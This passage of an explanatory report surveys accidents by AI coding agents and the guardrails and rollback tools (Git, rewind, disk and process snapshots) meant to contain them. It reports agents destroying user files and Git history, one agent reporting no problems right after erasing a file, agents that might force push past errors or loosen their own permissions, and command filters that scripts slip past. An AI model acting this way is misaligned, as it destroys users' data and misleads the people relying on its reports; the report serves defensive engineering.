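The harm outside the project was split roughly equally among system files, the user's own files and secrets. In one case, an agent copied the empty placeholders that Apple's iCloud leaves on a computer for files stored online, then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. A checkpoint of the project folder would not have included any of them.

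"Unaware" means that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. As in Lemkin's case, a user who asks the agent what it damaged may get a confident but wrong answer. The unrecoverable 40% consists of 23% with total loss, such as personal files without a backup, and 17% with partial loss, such as work not yet committed to Git. Many of the easy recoveries needed only a Git command, while the harder ones relied on backups.

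Recoverability is unknown for 27 of the 207 reports, so the unrecoverable share could be from about 35%, if all 27 were recoverable, to about 48%, if none were. The agent's reaction is unknown for 55 reports, so the share in which the agent was unaware could be from about 50% to 76%.

A bigger problem is that people choose what to report. They are probably more likely to write about losing a home directory than about a file they restored in ten seconds, so the 40% is almost certainly too high for agents' mistakes in general. Secret leaks may be underrepresented because victims often don't notice them. The counts per harness partly reflect how many people use each product and where they complain, so they don't rank the products by safety. The study gives no accident rate per session or per user.

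Combining incidents with exploits also obscures how often harm occurs without an adversary. In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products involved an adversary, but 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm did not. Data loss was the most common of those 72 harms, with 32 cases, and the most common cause was an action on the wrong target, such as a production path instead of a test one. An agent doing its ordinary work is probably a greater danger to a small shop owner's data than an attacker is.

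### What the three common guardrails cover

Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses, using source code and documentation from around spring 2026. Most combine three kinds of guardrail that cover different things.

| Harness | Built-in tools, in the project | Built-in tools, outside it | Default command filter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks before writing | asks | about 150 rules | optional |
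| Codex CLI | allows | asks to read, denies writing | 120 rules | on, with fallback |
| OpenCode | allows | asks | 10 rules | none |
| Gemini CLI | asks before writing | denies | 75 rules | optional |
| Cursor | allows | allows | none | on, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | asks before writing | denies | 122 rules | optional |

Policies on built-in tools apply to the harness's own functions for reading and editing files. The harness runs these functions itself, so it has the exact path and can allow the operation, refuse it or prompt the user. But agents also run shell commands, which start other programs, and the policies don't control what those programs do to the same files. This gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports. In the preprint, shell commands account for 65% of all damage.

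Filters on command text, which check the wording of a shell command against a list of patterns before it runs, were meant to close that gap. But the wording doesn't determine the effect. Many different commands can delete a file, and a routine build command can start a script that does almost anything. Filters that missed a command's effect were a factor in 52 reports. The number of rules in the table is therefore a weak measure of protection.

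In a sandbox, the operating system blocks access to files outside a permitted area, however the agent words its command. The sandbox does not protect files inside that area, which normally includes the project the agent is editing. "Fallback" in the table means that the harness offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. A poor fit between sandbox and task contributed to 41 reports.

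Most reports had more than one cause. Zhong and colleagues found that the harness contributed to 218 of the 290, the model to 168 and the user's review to 105. The preprint gave 226 for the harness, so these totals depend somewhat on how the researchers defined their categories. The model took a wrong action in 130 reports and failed to follow an instruction in 56. In 28 of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of a long conversation. Only 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

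A user may be unable to find out which protections a product has. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) checked 40 harnesses, 27 of them open-source, for ten security mechanisms. Of the 400 combinations, it confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83. A systematic search of source code and official product material left the other 112 unresolved.

### What a tighter boundary costs

Tight limits also block legitimate work. Some of the reports describe sandboxes that stopped test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. When Zhong and colleagues gave several harnesses 112 routine file tasks, Gemini CLI completed 75% of them, compared with 96% to 100% for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Most of its failures occurred because it would not access paths outside the project. It also interrupted the user most often, averaging 2.2 times per task, while the other three averaged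 0.4 to 1.3.

A single approval prompt takes little effort to answer, but a long session can produce hundreds. Users then approve everything, and in 80 of the 290 reports they had approved the harmful action automatically, for instance through YOLO mode or a standing permission. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command whose effect the user could not have worked out. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

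In July 2026, after OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that this most commonly happened with full access enabled and the sandbox off (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model would try to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, then delete the real home directory by mistake. A sandbox that denied writes to the home directory would have blocked the deletion and returned an error.

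Some ways of tightening the boundary interrupt the user less than others. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code run commands inside a sandbox without asking cut permission prompts by 84%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites this figure and adds that the approach works only if the sandbox is correctly configured. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets agents edit freely in the user's workflow and data directories but prompts the user before they write anywhere else in the home directory. Its developers chose this boundary because an agent could loosen its own permissions by changing its settings elsewhere in the home directory.

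Removing access that the task never needed is the least disruptive measure, since it creates no prompts. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on questions about live cloud systems with read-only credentials, which were all that an investigation required. Similarly, the shop owner's agent doesn't need the production password, the hosting account or her open email to add a phone field, so she can withhold all three without slowing it down.

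## Checkpointing code with Git and built-in rewind

Tighter permissions can't prevent every mistake in files that an agent has to edit, so the user also needs earlier copies of them. Common ways to keep these are ordinary Git commits, a hidden second Git repository that the tool maintains, and backups that the harness makes when the agent uses its editing tools.

### Ordinary Git commits

A Git repository stores the recorded versions of a project, normally in the project's `.git` folder. When someone makes a commit, Git saves the contents of each changed file as an object named by its hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from those contents. The commit links file names to objects and points to the previous commit. A branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work. Git also keeps an index, which lists the files for the next commit and their hashes.

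Git doesn't record a new file until someone adds it, and a project can list files for Git to ignore. Developers usually list configuration files that contain passwords, because anyone with a copy of the repository could otherwise read the passwords. Git therefore has no earlier version of those files to restore.

Git keeps a commit as long as a branch leads to it. If an agent moves a branch back to an earlier commit, the later commits seem to vanish, but Git normally keeps a local log of the branch's former positions. By default, the log entries for such commits last 30 days, which is usually long enough to find them again. The log does not include uncommitted changes.

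The main weakness of commits is that people forget to make them. Replit's agent commits automatically at milestones and writes a description of each commit, according to Replit's *Version control*. A milestone is typically a finished feature, so a file that the agent creates and deletes between two milestones may appear in neither commit. A separate File History keeps 30 days of the edits that the user types into Replit's editor. The agent's checkpoints, manual commits and File History share one repository, so damage to it could affect all of them.

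### A hidden second repository

Git can keep a repository's data in a different folder from the files it records. Several tools use this to keep their own second repository, which saves the project's files without adding anything to the user's branches.

Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, saves a commit to a hidden repository when the user approves a call to a file-editing tool. Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* gives the repository's location as a folder under `~/.gemini/history`. Gemini CLI also saves the conversation and the call that was about to run. Restoring the checkpoint brings back the files and the conversation, then offers the same call again so the user can change or decline it. The feature is off by default.

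The command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has an experimental checkpointing feature. It saves the files for each turn of the conversation and for individual tool calls within a turn, as Kiro's *Checkpointing* explains. A default restore reverts changed files and brings back deleted ones but keeps files created since the checkpoint. A "hard" restore also deletes those new files. Kiro removes the hidden repository that holds the checkpoints when the session ends, so users can't restore from them afterward.

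A coding agent can restore only the versions it has saved, so the timing of its checkpoints matters. IBM's coding assistant, Bob, saves at the start of a task and before it modifies files, but not automatically before it runs commands. If one command generates a report and a later one deletes it, and Bob edits no files in between, no checkpoint contains the report. Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, also saves before shell commands that it classes as destructive, including `rm` (delete), `mv` (move) and `git reset`. But it makes at most one checkpoint per folder per turn, so it can miss a file that the agent writes and deletes in the same turn. A list of dangerous commands has the same gap as the command filters that Zhong and colleagues studied, because a script can delete files without using any command on the list.

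A hidden repository may omit ignored files. The one in Docker's agent copies the project's ignore rules, so, like the project's own Git, it leaves out the configuration file with the passwords. It also works only inside a Git project.

OpenAI's Codex used to keep its snapshots in the project's repository. The code change *feat: git tooling for undo* introduced "ghost commits", which did not appear in the project's history because no branch referred to them. Codex could restore files from them, but anything that destroyed the objects in `.git` would have destroyed them too. OpenAI removed the feature around April 2026, according to *Commit Graph*, a mirror of its code history. The undo command now only reports that it is unavailable, so Codex users have to rely on Git.

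### Backups made by the editing tools

Claude Code uses a narrower method, in which the harness copies a file before the agent changes it with an editing tool. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which covers the developer kit for building on the same system, lists these tools as Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. On a rewind, the harness restores the saved contents and deletes files that these tools created after the checkpoint.

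Claude Code starts a new checkpoint with each user prompt. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both, even after closing and resuming the session. According to Anthropic's documentation as of September 2026, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. It deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, unless the user sets a different period. A rewind after that can fail with a message that no files were restored.

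According to the same documentation, rewind does not track files changed by shell commands. It also doesn't normally capture the user's manual edits or edits from other concurrent sessions, unless they affect a file that the current session has also edited. Rewind skips symbolic and hard links, which are extra names for files that may be stored elsewhere, and warns the user how many files it skipped. This can affect ordinary projects because the package manager pnpm puts hard-linked files in them.

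Other tools have similar limits. Checkpoints in Kiro's graphical editor exclude changes made by shell commands and connected MCP tools, according to *Checkpoints*. The company behind the code editor Cursor describes its checkpoints as local copies of the agent's changes that are separate from Git and exclude manual edits. Cursor removes them automatically, but its documentation doesn't specify how long it keeps them. According to a reply in the forum thread *Checkpoint storage question*, they survive a restart but disappear when the user deletes the chat. Cursor 3 still creates a checkpoint for every prompt that leads to code changes, according to *Cursor 3: Where are the checkpoints?*.

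Commands with the same name can restore different things. Gemini CLI has a `/rewind` command in addition to its hidden repository, and according to Gemini CLI's *Rewind*, the command undoes only file changes made by the editing tools. According to Kiro's *Rewind* (2026), `/rewind` in Kiro's command-line edition starts a new branch of the conversation and leaves every file unchanged. A user who switches between these tools could easily believe that she has restored her files when she has only gone back in the conversation.

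### One session, three methods

Suppose the shop owner commits her work and then asks the agent for the phone field. The agent does five things:

1. It edits the customer form, which Git tracks, with an editing tool.
2. It creates a new file for checking phone numbers with an editing tool, and nobody adds the file to Git.
3. It deletes an old form, which Git also tracks, with a shell command.
4. It changes the database address in the ignored configuration file with an editing tool.
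5. It deletes the `.git` folder with a shell command while trying to fix a Git error.

The table's entries for the hidden repository apply if the tool saved the project at the start of the session, followed its ignore rules and stored the copy outside the project.

| The agent's action | Ordinary commits | Hidden repository | Edit backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the customer form | Old text returns | Old text returns | Old text returns |
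| Creates an untracked file | File stays until someone deletes it | File stays or goes, depending on the restore mode | Rewind deletes the file |
| Deletes the old form by shell | File returns | File returns | File stays lost |
| Edits the ignored configuration file | New settings stay | New settings stay | Old settings return |
| Deletes the `.git` folder | History is lost, and so are the recoveries above | Project files return, but not their history | History stays lost |

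The configuration file is the only item here that can't be restored without the edit backups, and they cover it only because the agent used an editing tool. If the agent had changed the database address with a shell command, the owner would need her own copy of the file. Her commit can restore both forms until the fifth action, after which it can restore nothing unless another copy of the repository exists.

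Using `git clean` to restore a project to a clean state can also delete untracked files that the owner wrote and forgot to add. It is safer to check the command's preview first, or to delete the agent's new file by name.

None of these methods restores packages installed outside the project, which would require a snapshot of the whole disk, or removes the phone column from the database. If the user restores only the files and keeps the conversation, she may need to tell the model that the files have changed, as Gemini CLI's documentation advises.

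### Undo with several agents at work

An undo can also remove work the user wanted to keep. If one agent is adding the phone field while another fixes the checkout page in the same folder, restoring the whole folder to an earlier state removes the checkout fix along with the phone field.

In June 2026, GitHub warned that a rewind in Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, returned the entire workspace to the snapshot, undoing even the user's manual edits and the results of shell commands. It also deleted every file created since the snapshot, and the user could not reverse the rewind. By September, GitHub described a different design, in which Copilot CLI restores only files that Copilot changed. It skips any file whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote, so someone else's later edits survive. It also skips files over 10 MB and saves no file changes for a turn that changed more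 than 500 files. The September page still includes the old warning, which contradicts the new description, so it is safer to try a rewind on a test project before relying on it.

Kiro's graphical edition has no such check. It restores the whole saved file, which erases any manual edits made after the snapshot. Claude Code could also erase another session's work when both sessions have edited the same file, because its backups then include the other session's changes.

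An undo that skips files others have edited can still break the program. If the second agent's checkout page now uses the first agent's phone-number validation, removing that validation breaks the page even though the undo doesn't change the page's code. The owner would have to rerun her tests after the undo.

Claude Code can also do parallel work within a single session by giving parts of a job to subagents, which are agents with their own conversations. Rewind undoes edits by only one type of subagent, a "forked skill" running in the foreground. Anthropic tells users to revert other subagents' edits with Git. Rewind therefore gives the least protection to large jobs split among many subagents, even though such jobs probably need it most.

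Giving each agent its own Git worktree avoids most of these collisions. A worktree is a separate folder with its own copy of the project's files, usually on its own branch, so the owner can discard one agent's folder without affecting another's. The Codex app has built-in worktree support so that agents can work in parallel, according to OpenAI's *Codex app features*. But all worktrees of a project share one Git database, so an agent that damages it affects every other agent. Only a full separate copy of the repository prevents that.

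The editor can also interfere with an agent's work. In the forum thread *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, the user Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported that all uncommitted changes had disappeared while an agent was working. A reply on Cursor's behalf attributed this to an apparent bug in an internal operation, not to checkpoints, which don't use Git. The changes were probably recoverable, because `git stash` saves uncommitted work in the repository so that it can be restored later.

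### The alleged deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a software developer alleged on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The post is no longer on Reddit, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September, quotes an archived copy. The other press reports also rely on that post, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

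By this account, the developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the eleventh required the agent to delete and rebuild an old test environment containing 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but leads to another folder on the same computer, and these junctions led to the live files.

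The agent allegedly wrote its own Python script for the deletion. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, but it followed junctions, a different type of link, and deleted the live files as well as the test copy. It deleted 55,550 files in total, including 7,332 from the test copy. These figures are consistent, but they don't prove the account. The agent then reportedly told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

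The script also allegedly deleted the folders in `.git` that hold Git's objects, branch names and logs. The index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but it couldn't be used to restore the files because it contains only their names and hashes, and a file's contents can't be recovered from its hash. Losing the logs also removed the usual way to find commits that no branch leads to.

Claude Code's rewind would not have covered this deletion because a script performed it, not an editing tool. Even a tool that saves a checkpoint before commands such as `rm` could have missed a Python script. A hidden repository might have helped if it had saved the live folder before the deletion and kept its data outside that folder.

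There is no public evidence that the developer recovered the files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (6 October 2026) reports no recovery and stresses that a local Git repository is not an independent backup. The archived post that TechRadar quoted indicates that the developer had not been using GitHub properly. Reddit commenters suggested file-recovery software or Windows Shadow Copy, which can hold earlier versions of files if it was running before the deletion.

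Recovery software is a weak last resort. After a Cursor agent allegedly wiped another user's drive, a reply in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything* advised the user to stop writing to the disk immediately, because new data can overwrite deleted files. It added that the chances of recovery are usually low on solid-state drives. On these drives, the operating system uses a function called TRIM to mark deleted space for the drive to erase.

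In a case from August 2026 that ended better, a developer rebuilt most of his data although he had no daily backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He used Git, session logs and nix, a package manager that can reinstall software from a written configuration. Session logs can help because they often contain the text of files that the agent has read or written, but they won't contain files that it never opened.

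### A remote copy that the agent cannot rewrite

A remote is a copy of a Git repository stored elsewhere, often on GitHub, and sending new commits to it is called pushing. In the alleged case, a recent push would have saved most of the committed work, because the script could only reach files on that computer.

An ordinary remote is less safe if the agent can push to it. The agent can use a "force push" to replace a remote branch's history, and with broad enough credentials it may be able to delete the branch or the whole repository. If Git rejects a normal push, the agent might force push just to get past the error. A scheduled job that makes the remote an exact mirror of the local repository can also copy local damage to the remote.

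Replit protects Git history by storing the agent's commits in a separate, append-only Git remote, where the agent cannot delete or replace them. If the agent damages the `.git` folder in its workspace, Replit can rebuild the repository from those commits.

The protection depends on the remote server, which is outside the workspace and can reject a forced push no matter what command the agent runs. The agent can still add a bad commit, but the good commit before it remains available.

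Users of other tools can get something similar by protecting a branch on GitHub against force pushes and deletion. They also have to give the agent a credential that cannot change the protection or delete the repository. But a password committed by mistake stays in an append-only history, so the owner has to replace the password.

The remote also lacks any uncommitted work, including the ignored configuration file. The owner can keep those settings in a password manager that the agent cannot open.

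Rewind is the most convenient way for a developer to undo an edit she dislikes a minute after the agent made it. She should still commit before each session and whenever the application works, because those commits remain after the tool deletes its own backups. If she lets the agent run shell commands, it can damage both the local commits and the tool's backups, so she also needs to push her work to a remote that the agent cannot rewrite.

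## Snapshotting the whole workspace

A pushed commit doesn't bring back the ignored configuration file, a package the agent replaced elsewhere on the disk, or the contents of the test server's memory. A snapshot of the whole disk includes every file, whether or not Git tracks it, and some products also save the running programs. Copying an entire disk before every step would be slow and take a lot of storage, so most of these products use copy-on-write.

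### Copy-on-write on Replit's disks

In an older engineering post, Replit describes keeping each project on a virtual disk that a separate storage server supplies over the network. The server divides the disk into blocks of 16 MiB (about 17 million bytes) and keeps them in Google's cloud storage. Each block has its own identifier, and a small list called the manifest records which block belongs at each position.

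Suppose the shop owner's disk has only four blocks:

1. The manifest lists blocks A, B, C and D.
2. The agent edits the customer form, which is in block B. The server leaves the stored B alone and gives the changed contents a new identifier, E.
3. To save the new state, the server copies the manifest and puts E in B's place, so the new manifest lists A, E, C and D. It keeps the old manifest too.
4. To restore the earlier state, the server only has to use the first manifest again, because B is still in storage.

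A real 10 GiB disk has 640 such blocks. Ten checkpoints that each change five blocks add 50 blocks, or 800 MiB, while ten full copies add 100 GiB, which is 128 times as much. Each manifest adds only 10 KiB, since it holds 640 identifiers of 16 bytes each.

The saving depends on where the changes fall. Changing a single letter replaces a whole 16 MiB block, so an agent that made a tiny change in all 640 blocks would add the full 10 GiB. Btrfs, the file system on these disks, also writes to new locations both the changed data and the index structures that lead to it, so even a small edit may affect several blocks.

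Replit built this system to allow larger projects, and the history was an unplanned benefit. Before that, it saved a full copy of a project whenever any file changed. This used about half the processor time on its machines and was one reason Replit limited projects to 1 GiB.

A snapshot taken during a write could contain an incomplete update. Replit's engineers tested for this by cutting the network connection at random moments, which corrupted disks within seconds. They solved the problem by detecting the sequence of writes that Btrfs uses to complete an update. The server now saves only when that sequence finishes and discards anything newer if the connection drops.

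Keeping every version forever would still use too much space, so Replit spaces the saved versions further apart as they get older. A cleanup program then deletes blocks that no manifest lists. Deleting one old version may free little space, because newer versions still use most of its blocks. Copy-on-write snapshots are not independent backups, because they share blocks. If the storage lost block A, every version that includes it would be damaged.

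### What each kind of snapshot captures

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system. A snapshot of one can save everything in its memory, including programs the user has forgotten about. A process checkpoint saves only chosen programs. The usual Linux tool for this is CRIU, which saves a program's memory to disk, along with a record of its open files and network connections.

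The times below are typical ranges that Dong and colleagues give for saving a state.

| Method | Files | Running programs | Time to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | The copied folder | None | 0.1 to 10 s |
| File system snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Everything on that file system | None | 0.01 to 0.1 s |
| Virtual-machine snapshot (Firecracker) | Only with a separate disk snapshot | All of them | 0.2 to 2 s |
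| Process checkpoint (CRIU, saving only changes) | Only with a separate copy or snapshot | The chosen ones | 0.1 to 1 s |

Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, saves a machine's memory but not its disk, so an operator who wants both has to save the disk at the same moment. Commercial sandboxes such as E2B, which is built on Firecracker, save both for their customers. Some operators use such snapshots to stop paying for idle machines. Kubernetes' *Snapshots* explains how to freeze a sandbox with its files and memory and resume it later.

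For a database hosted elsewhere, the owner still needs the provider's own history.

### Restoring files without memory

The shop's test server might read the customer form from disk when it starts and then keep it in memory. The agent adds the phone field to the file and restarts the server. When the owner restores yesterday's files, the form on disk no longer has a phone field, but the server still shows one because restoring files doesn't change its memory. An agent that checks the page in a browser could conclude that the rollback failed and try to remove a field that isn't in the file. If the server also writes its settings to disk when it shuts down, it may put some of the undone changes back.

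Restarting the server fixes this, because it then reads the restored files. A restart doesn't help if the useful state existed only in memory, such as the variables of an interactive Python session or a calculation that had been running for two hours.

A crash causes the opposite problem, since the files survive but the memory is lost. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of crashes on 50 tasks that an agent had already completed in an undisturbed run. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs for agents. The researchers caused one failure at a random point in each task. When they restored only the conversation and replayed the remaining recorded commands, 6% of the tasks succeeded. Restoring the files as well raised this to 48%.

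When a live model chose the next steps, 28% of tasks succeeded with only the conversation restored and 34% with both the conversation and files restored. A live model can repair some of what is missing, but Wu, Chang and colleagues found that its repairs could also disturb the environment further. The difference between 48% and 34% is only seven tasks, so some of it may be chance. Still, more than half of these tasks failed without the memory, even when the files were restored. Starting over worked but increased the median time to a solution by 55% with the live model and 81% in the replay.

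Terminal-Bench tasks often involve background programs, and ordinary file editing depends on them less. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system for running many agents on machines with limited memory, removes a sandbox and rebuilds it from files alone only under these conditions:

- The conversation and the record of progress are outside the sandbox.
- Every action starts a new program and relies on nothing that an earlier action left running.
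- All lasting changes are in designated folders.
- The last action and every program it started have finished, and the system has recorded the results.

If the agent has started a server that later steps need, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox in memory instead. These are good conditions for any user to check before relying on a file snapshot. The phone-number job meets them if the owner stops the test server first and restarts it after a rollback.

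### DeltaBox: returning to an earlier state in milliseconds

A harness can also use rollback to search for a solution. It tries several next steps from the same state, scores the results and returns to the most promising earlier state, which may be many steps back. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for such searches. In the searches they examined, a step changed on average 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files, so saving everything at each step meant copying mostly unchanged data. These figures come from the paper's version for a November conference, not the first release in May 2026.

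DeltaBox keeps the files in a stack of layers. A program that reads a file gets the version in the highest layer that contains it, and all writes go into the top layer. To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. To roll back, it switches to the layers that belonged to the chosen checkpoint and adds a fresh layer for new writes. Linux has a layered file system, OverlayFS, but its layers can't be changed while it is in use. Dong and colleagues changed it so that DeltaBox can switch layers while programs have files open.

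DeltaBox checkpoints memory with fork, a standard operating-system function that creates a second copy of a running program. The two copies share their memory until one writes to it. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the agent's working process and freezes the copy as a template. On a rollback, it stops the current process and forks the template again. The new process receives no commands until the matching files are in place. DeltaBox also writes a CRIU checkpoint to disk in the background, in case it must discard the template to save memory.

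Dong and colleagues recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each search had 30 rounds and needed about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. They then replayed the same checkpoints and restores on DeltaBox and five alternatives.

| System | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copied files, with earlier commands run again | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
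| Firecracker memory snapshots and a disk snapshot | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU and copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the 10.83 ms save caused no measurable delay. Restoring from the CRIU checkpoint took 9.29 ms. In replays of 12 complete searches, DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the time the model and its actions took, while E2B added 64% to 86% and CubeSandbox added 74% to 104%.

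Part of this lead comes from saving less. E2B and CubeSandbox restore the whole virtual machine, but DeltaBox restores only the agent's processes and the project folder under its control. A rollback doesn't change files elsewhere in the machine, so a package that the agent installed outside that folder would remain. The templates also take up memory. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its initial level within 28 checkpoints.

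DeltaBox's speed is useful for searches and for training models, where a system may restore states thousands of times. A person who presses undo twice a day would hardly notice the difference between 2 ms and half a second.

### Crab: saving only after a relevant change

DeltaBox uses fewer resources for each save, while Crab skips most saves. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that more than 75% of agent turns, such as those that only read a file, changed nothing that a recovery would need.

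The wording of a command is a poor guide to its effect, as with the command filters that Zhong and colleagues studied, and shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls in the Terminal-Bench recordings. Crab therefore uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system, to observe what each turn did to files, processes and memory. After each turn, it saves files, processes, both or neither.

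Avoiding process checkpoints, which save a sandbox's memory, matters most. On a server with fast disks, ZFS file system snapshots took at most 22 ms each, even when many ran at once. Saving 128 MB of memory from each of 16 sandboxes at the same time took 1.3 seconds, and saving 1 GB from each of 64 sandboxes took 47 seconds. A company that runs a hundred agents on one machine can't save their memory after every turn.

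In the main tests, with one crash per task, every recovery with Crab was correct, and tasks took at most 1.9% longer than without crashes or checkpoints. Saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine. These are the developers' own results on two benchmarks, and they don't guarantee correct recovery for every program an agent might start. Daytona, a company that sells sandboxes, gives an example in which 13 of 100 Claude Code turns needed a checkpoint, and only eight of those checkpoints had to include running programs.

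Frequent snapshots can add little running time on a less crowded machine. Guo and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call, using ZFS for the files and CRIU for changed memory. Nine system-administration tasks took 1% longer, and 16 build and configuration tasks took less than 3% longer. When each snapshot instead made full copies of the memory and changed files, the tasks took 20% and 59% longer, respectively.

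### Blockdiff: disk snapshots for Devin

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, works in a virtual machine. *Blockdiff* (Alberti, 2025) explains how Cognition saves the machine's disk so that users can reuse a prepared environment, pause a session or roll back.

The host computer stores the virtual disk as one large file. A copy-on-write copy of a 128 GB disk file took 0.008 seconds, compared with 24.5 seconds for an ordinary copy. Blockdiff, Cognition's open-source tool, then identifies which parts have changed since the copy was made. Scanning a 128 GB disk file can take 30 to 60 seconds even on the fastest drives, so the tool instead looks up in the host's file system where each part of the original and the copy is physically stored. Parts that share a physical location must be identical, so Blockdiff leaves them out and saves the rest in a snapshot file.

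Creating a 20 GB snapshot took about 200 ms by this method. Uploading it to remote storage at about 2 GB per second takes roughly ten more seconds, and until that finishes the snapshot exists only on the machine where the agent is working. It also contains only differences from a base disk, so nobody can restore it if the base is gone.

According to Alberti, snapshots on Amazon's EC2 cloud service had usually taken more than 30 minutes, and the new system cut this to "a couple of seconds", a 200-fold speed-up. These are the company's own figures, and Alberti does not publish the measurements behind them. Thirty minutes divided by 200 is nine seconds, so the two figures agree only loosely. Cognition also replaced its whole virtual machine system, so blockdiff alone can't account for the gain.

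In an earlier version of Devin's rollback, Cognition ran ZFS inside the virtual machine and, for reliability, only on the home folder. Rollbacks therefore left installed system packages in place, and users could see the snapshot program. Moving the snapshots to the host solved both problems. As of June 2025, Cognition had not yet settled how to save a machine's memory efficiently or replace the disk of a running machine.

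### A prototype that rolls back failed commands

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrowed the database idea of a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. His prototype runs harmless commands directly, blocks those on a list of dangerous commands, and saves a copy of the project before running any other command. If that command fails, the prototype restores the copy.

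Yan tested ten scenarios on a 250 MB Python project, five with valid commands and five with faulty or destructive ones. He reports that all 20 attempts in each of four categories succeeded. With so few attempts, the true failure rate in each category could still be as high as about 14%.

Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan gives the increase as 14.5%, but the correct figure is about 39%, since the prototype added 1.82 seconds to the original 4.69.

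The delay comes mostly from copying the project. Yan describes the method as a simulation of copy-on-write, but the prototype makes an ordinary copy of the files, so the delay grows with the size of the folder. At the same speed, a 10 GiB workspace would take well over a minute to copy before each such command. The test machine already used ZFS, which could have made a real copy-on-write snapshot, but Yan chose ordinary copying so the prototype would work on other systems.

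A more serious weakness is the rule for when to roll back. Every program returns an exit code when it finishes, and zero normally means success. The prototype restores the copy if the code is not zero and deletes the copy otherwise. But a command that deletes the wrong folder or empties a customer table normally returns zero, because it ran without error, so the prototype would delete the only copy that could have helped. The prototype is useful when an installation fails partway, but most of the damage in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected came from commands that ran without error. A safer version would keep the copy until a person or a test had checked the result, or hold the changes for review as YoloFS does.

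### Resetting a desktop but not the websites

Computer-use agents often work in a virtual machine with a desktop and a browser. A full snapshot suits them because much of their state is in memory, such as open windows, half-completed forms, and the page in each browser tab. The operator can save the desktop before a task and restore it exactly afterwards.

Restoring the machine doesn't undo changes on websites, which run on other companies' computers. Suppose the shop owner's agent cancels an order in her payment provider's dashboard, and she then restores the machine to five minutes earlier. The browser shows the order as active again because the old page is back in its memory, but the provider still has it as cancelled. Until someone reloads the page, an agent that relies on it may act on the cancelled order. The browser may also fail to reconnect if the site has since ended the old session.

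Some requests to outside services don't need undoing. Dong and colleagues note that DeltaBox can repeat a package download after a rollback, because repeating it does no harm.

In a game, by contrast, an agent's actions affect nothing outside the game. When Guo and colleagues let a model return to an earlier saved state after its character died in a Mario game, it scored 15 times as much as it did without that option. A shop owner testing her website can get some of this benefit by running a copy of the site, with a test database, in the same virtual machine as the browser, so that a snapshot covers all three.

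### Choosing a snapshot for the task

| Task | When to save | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes with the user present | Before each request | The disk, with servers restarted after a rollback |
| A long job with background programs | Every few turns, and before risky steps | Disk and memory |
| A search over many possible solutions | After each step that changes something | Disk and memory, on fast local storage |
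| Testing in a desktop browser | Before each test | The whole virtual machine, with test accounts |

The interval between checkpoints limits how much work a crash can destroy. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lets users set this interval, for example to every three turns. For recovering from mistakes, the age of the oldest checkpoint matters as much. If the agent damages a file on Monday and the owner notices on Friday, a hundred checkpoints from Thursday will not restore it. Spacing old versions further apart, as Replit does, is a sensible compromise.

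Running programs are worth saving only if a restart would lose something, because their memory is often the largest part of a snapshot. Wu, Chang and colleagues cite typical memory use of 185 MB for an agent's own software, with bursts above 4 GB when it runs tools. At 185 MB per save, saving the full memory after each of 100 turns would take 18.5 GB of storage, and the eight saves in Daytona's example would take about 1.5 GB.

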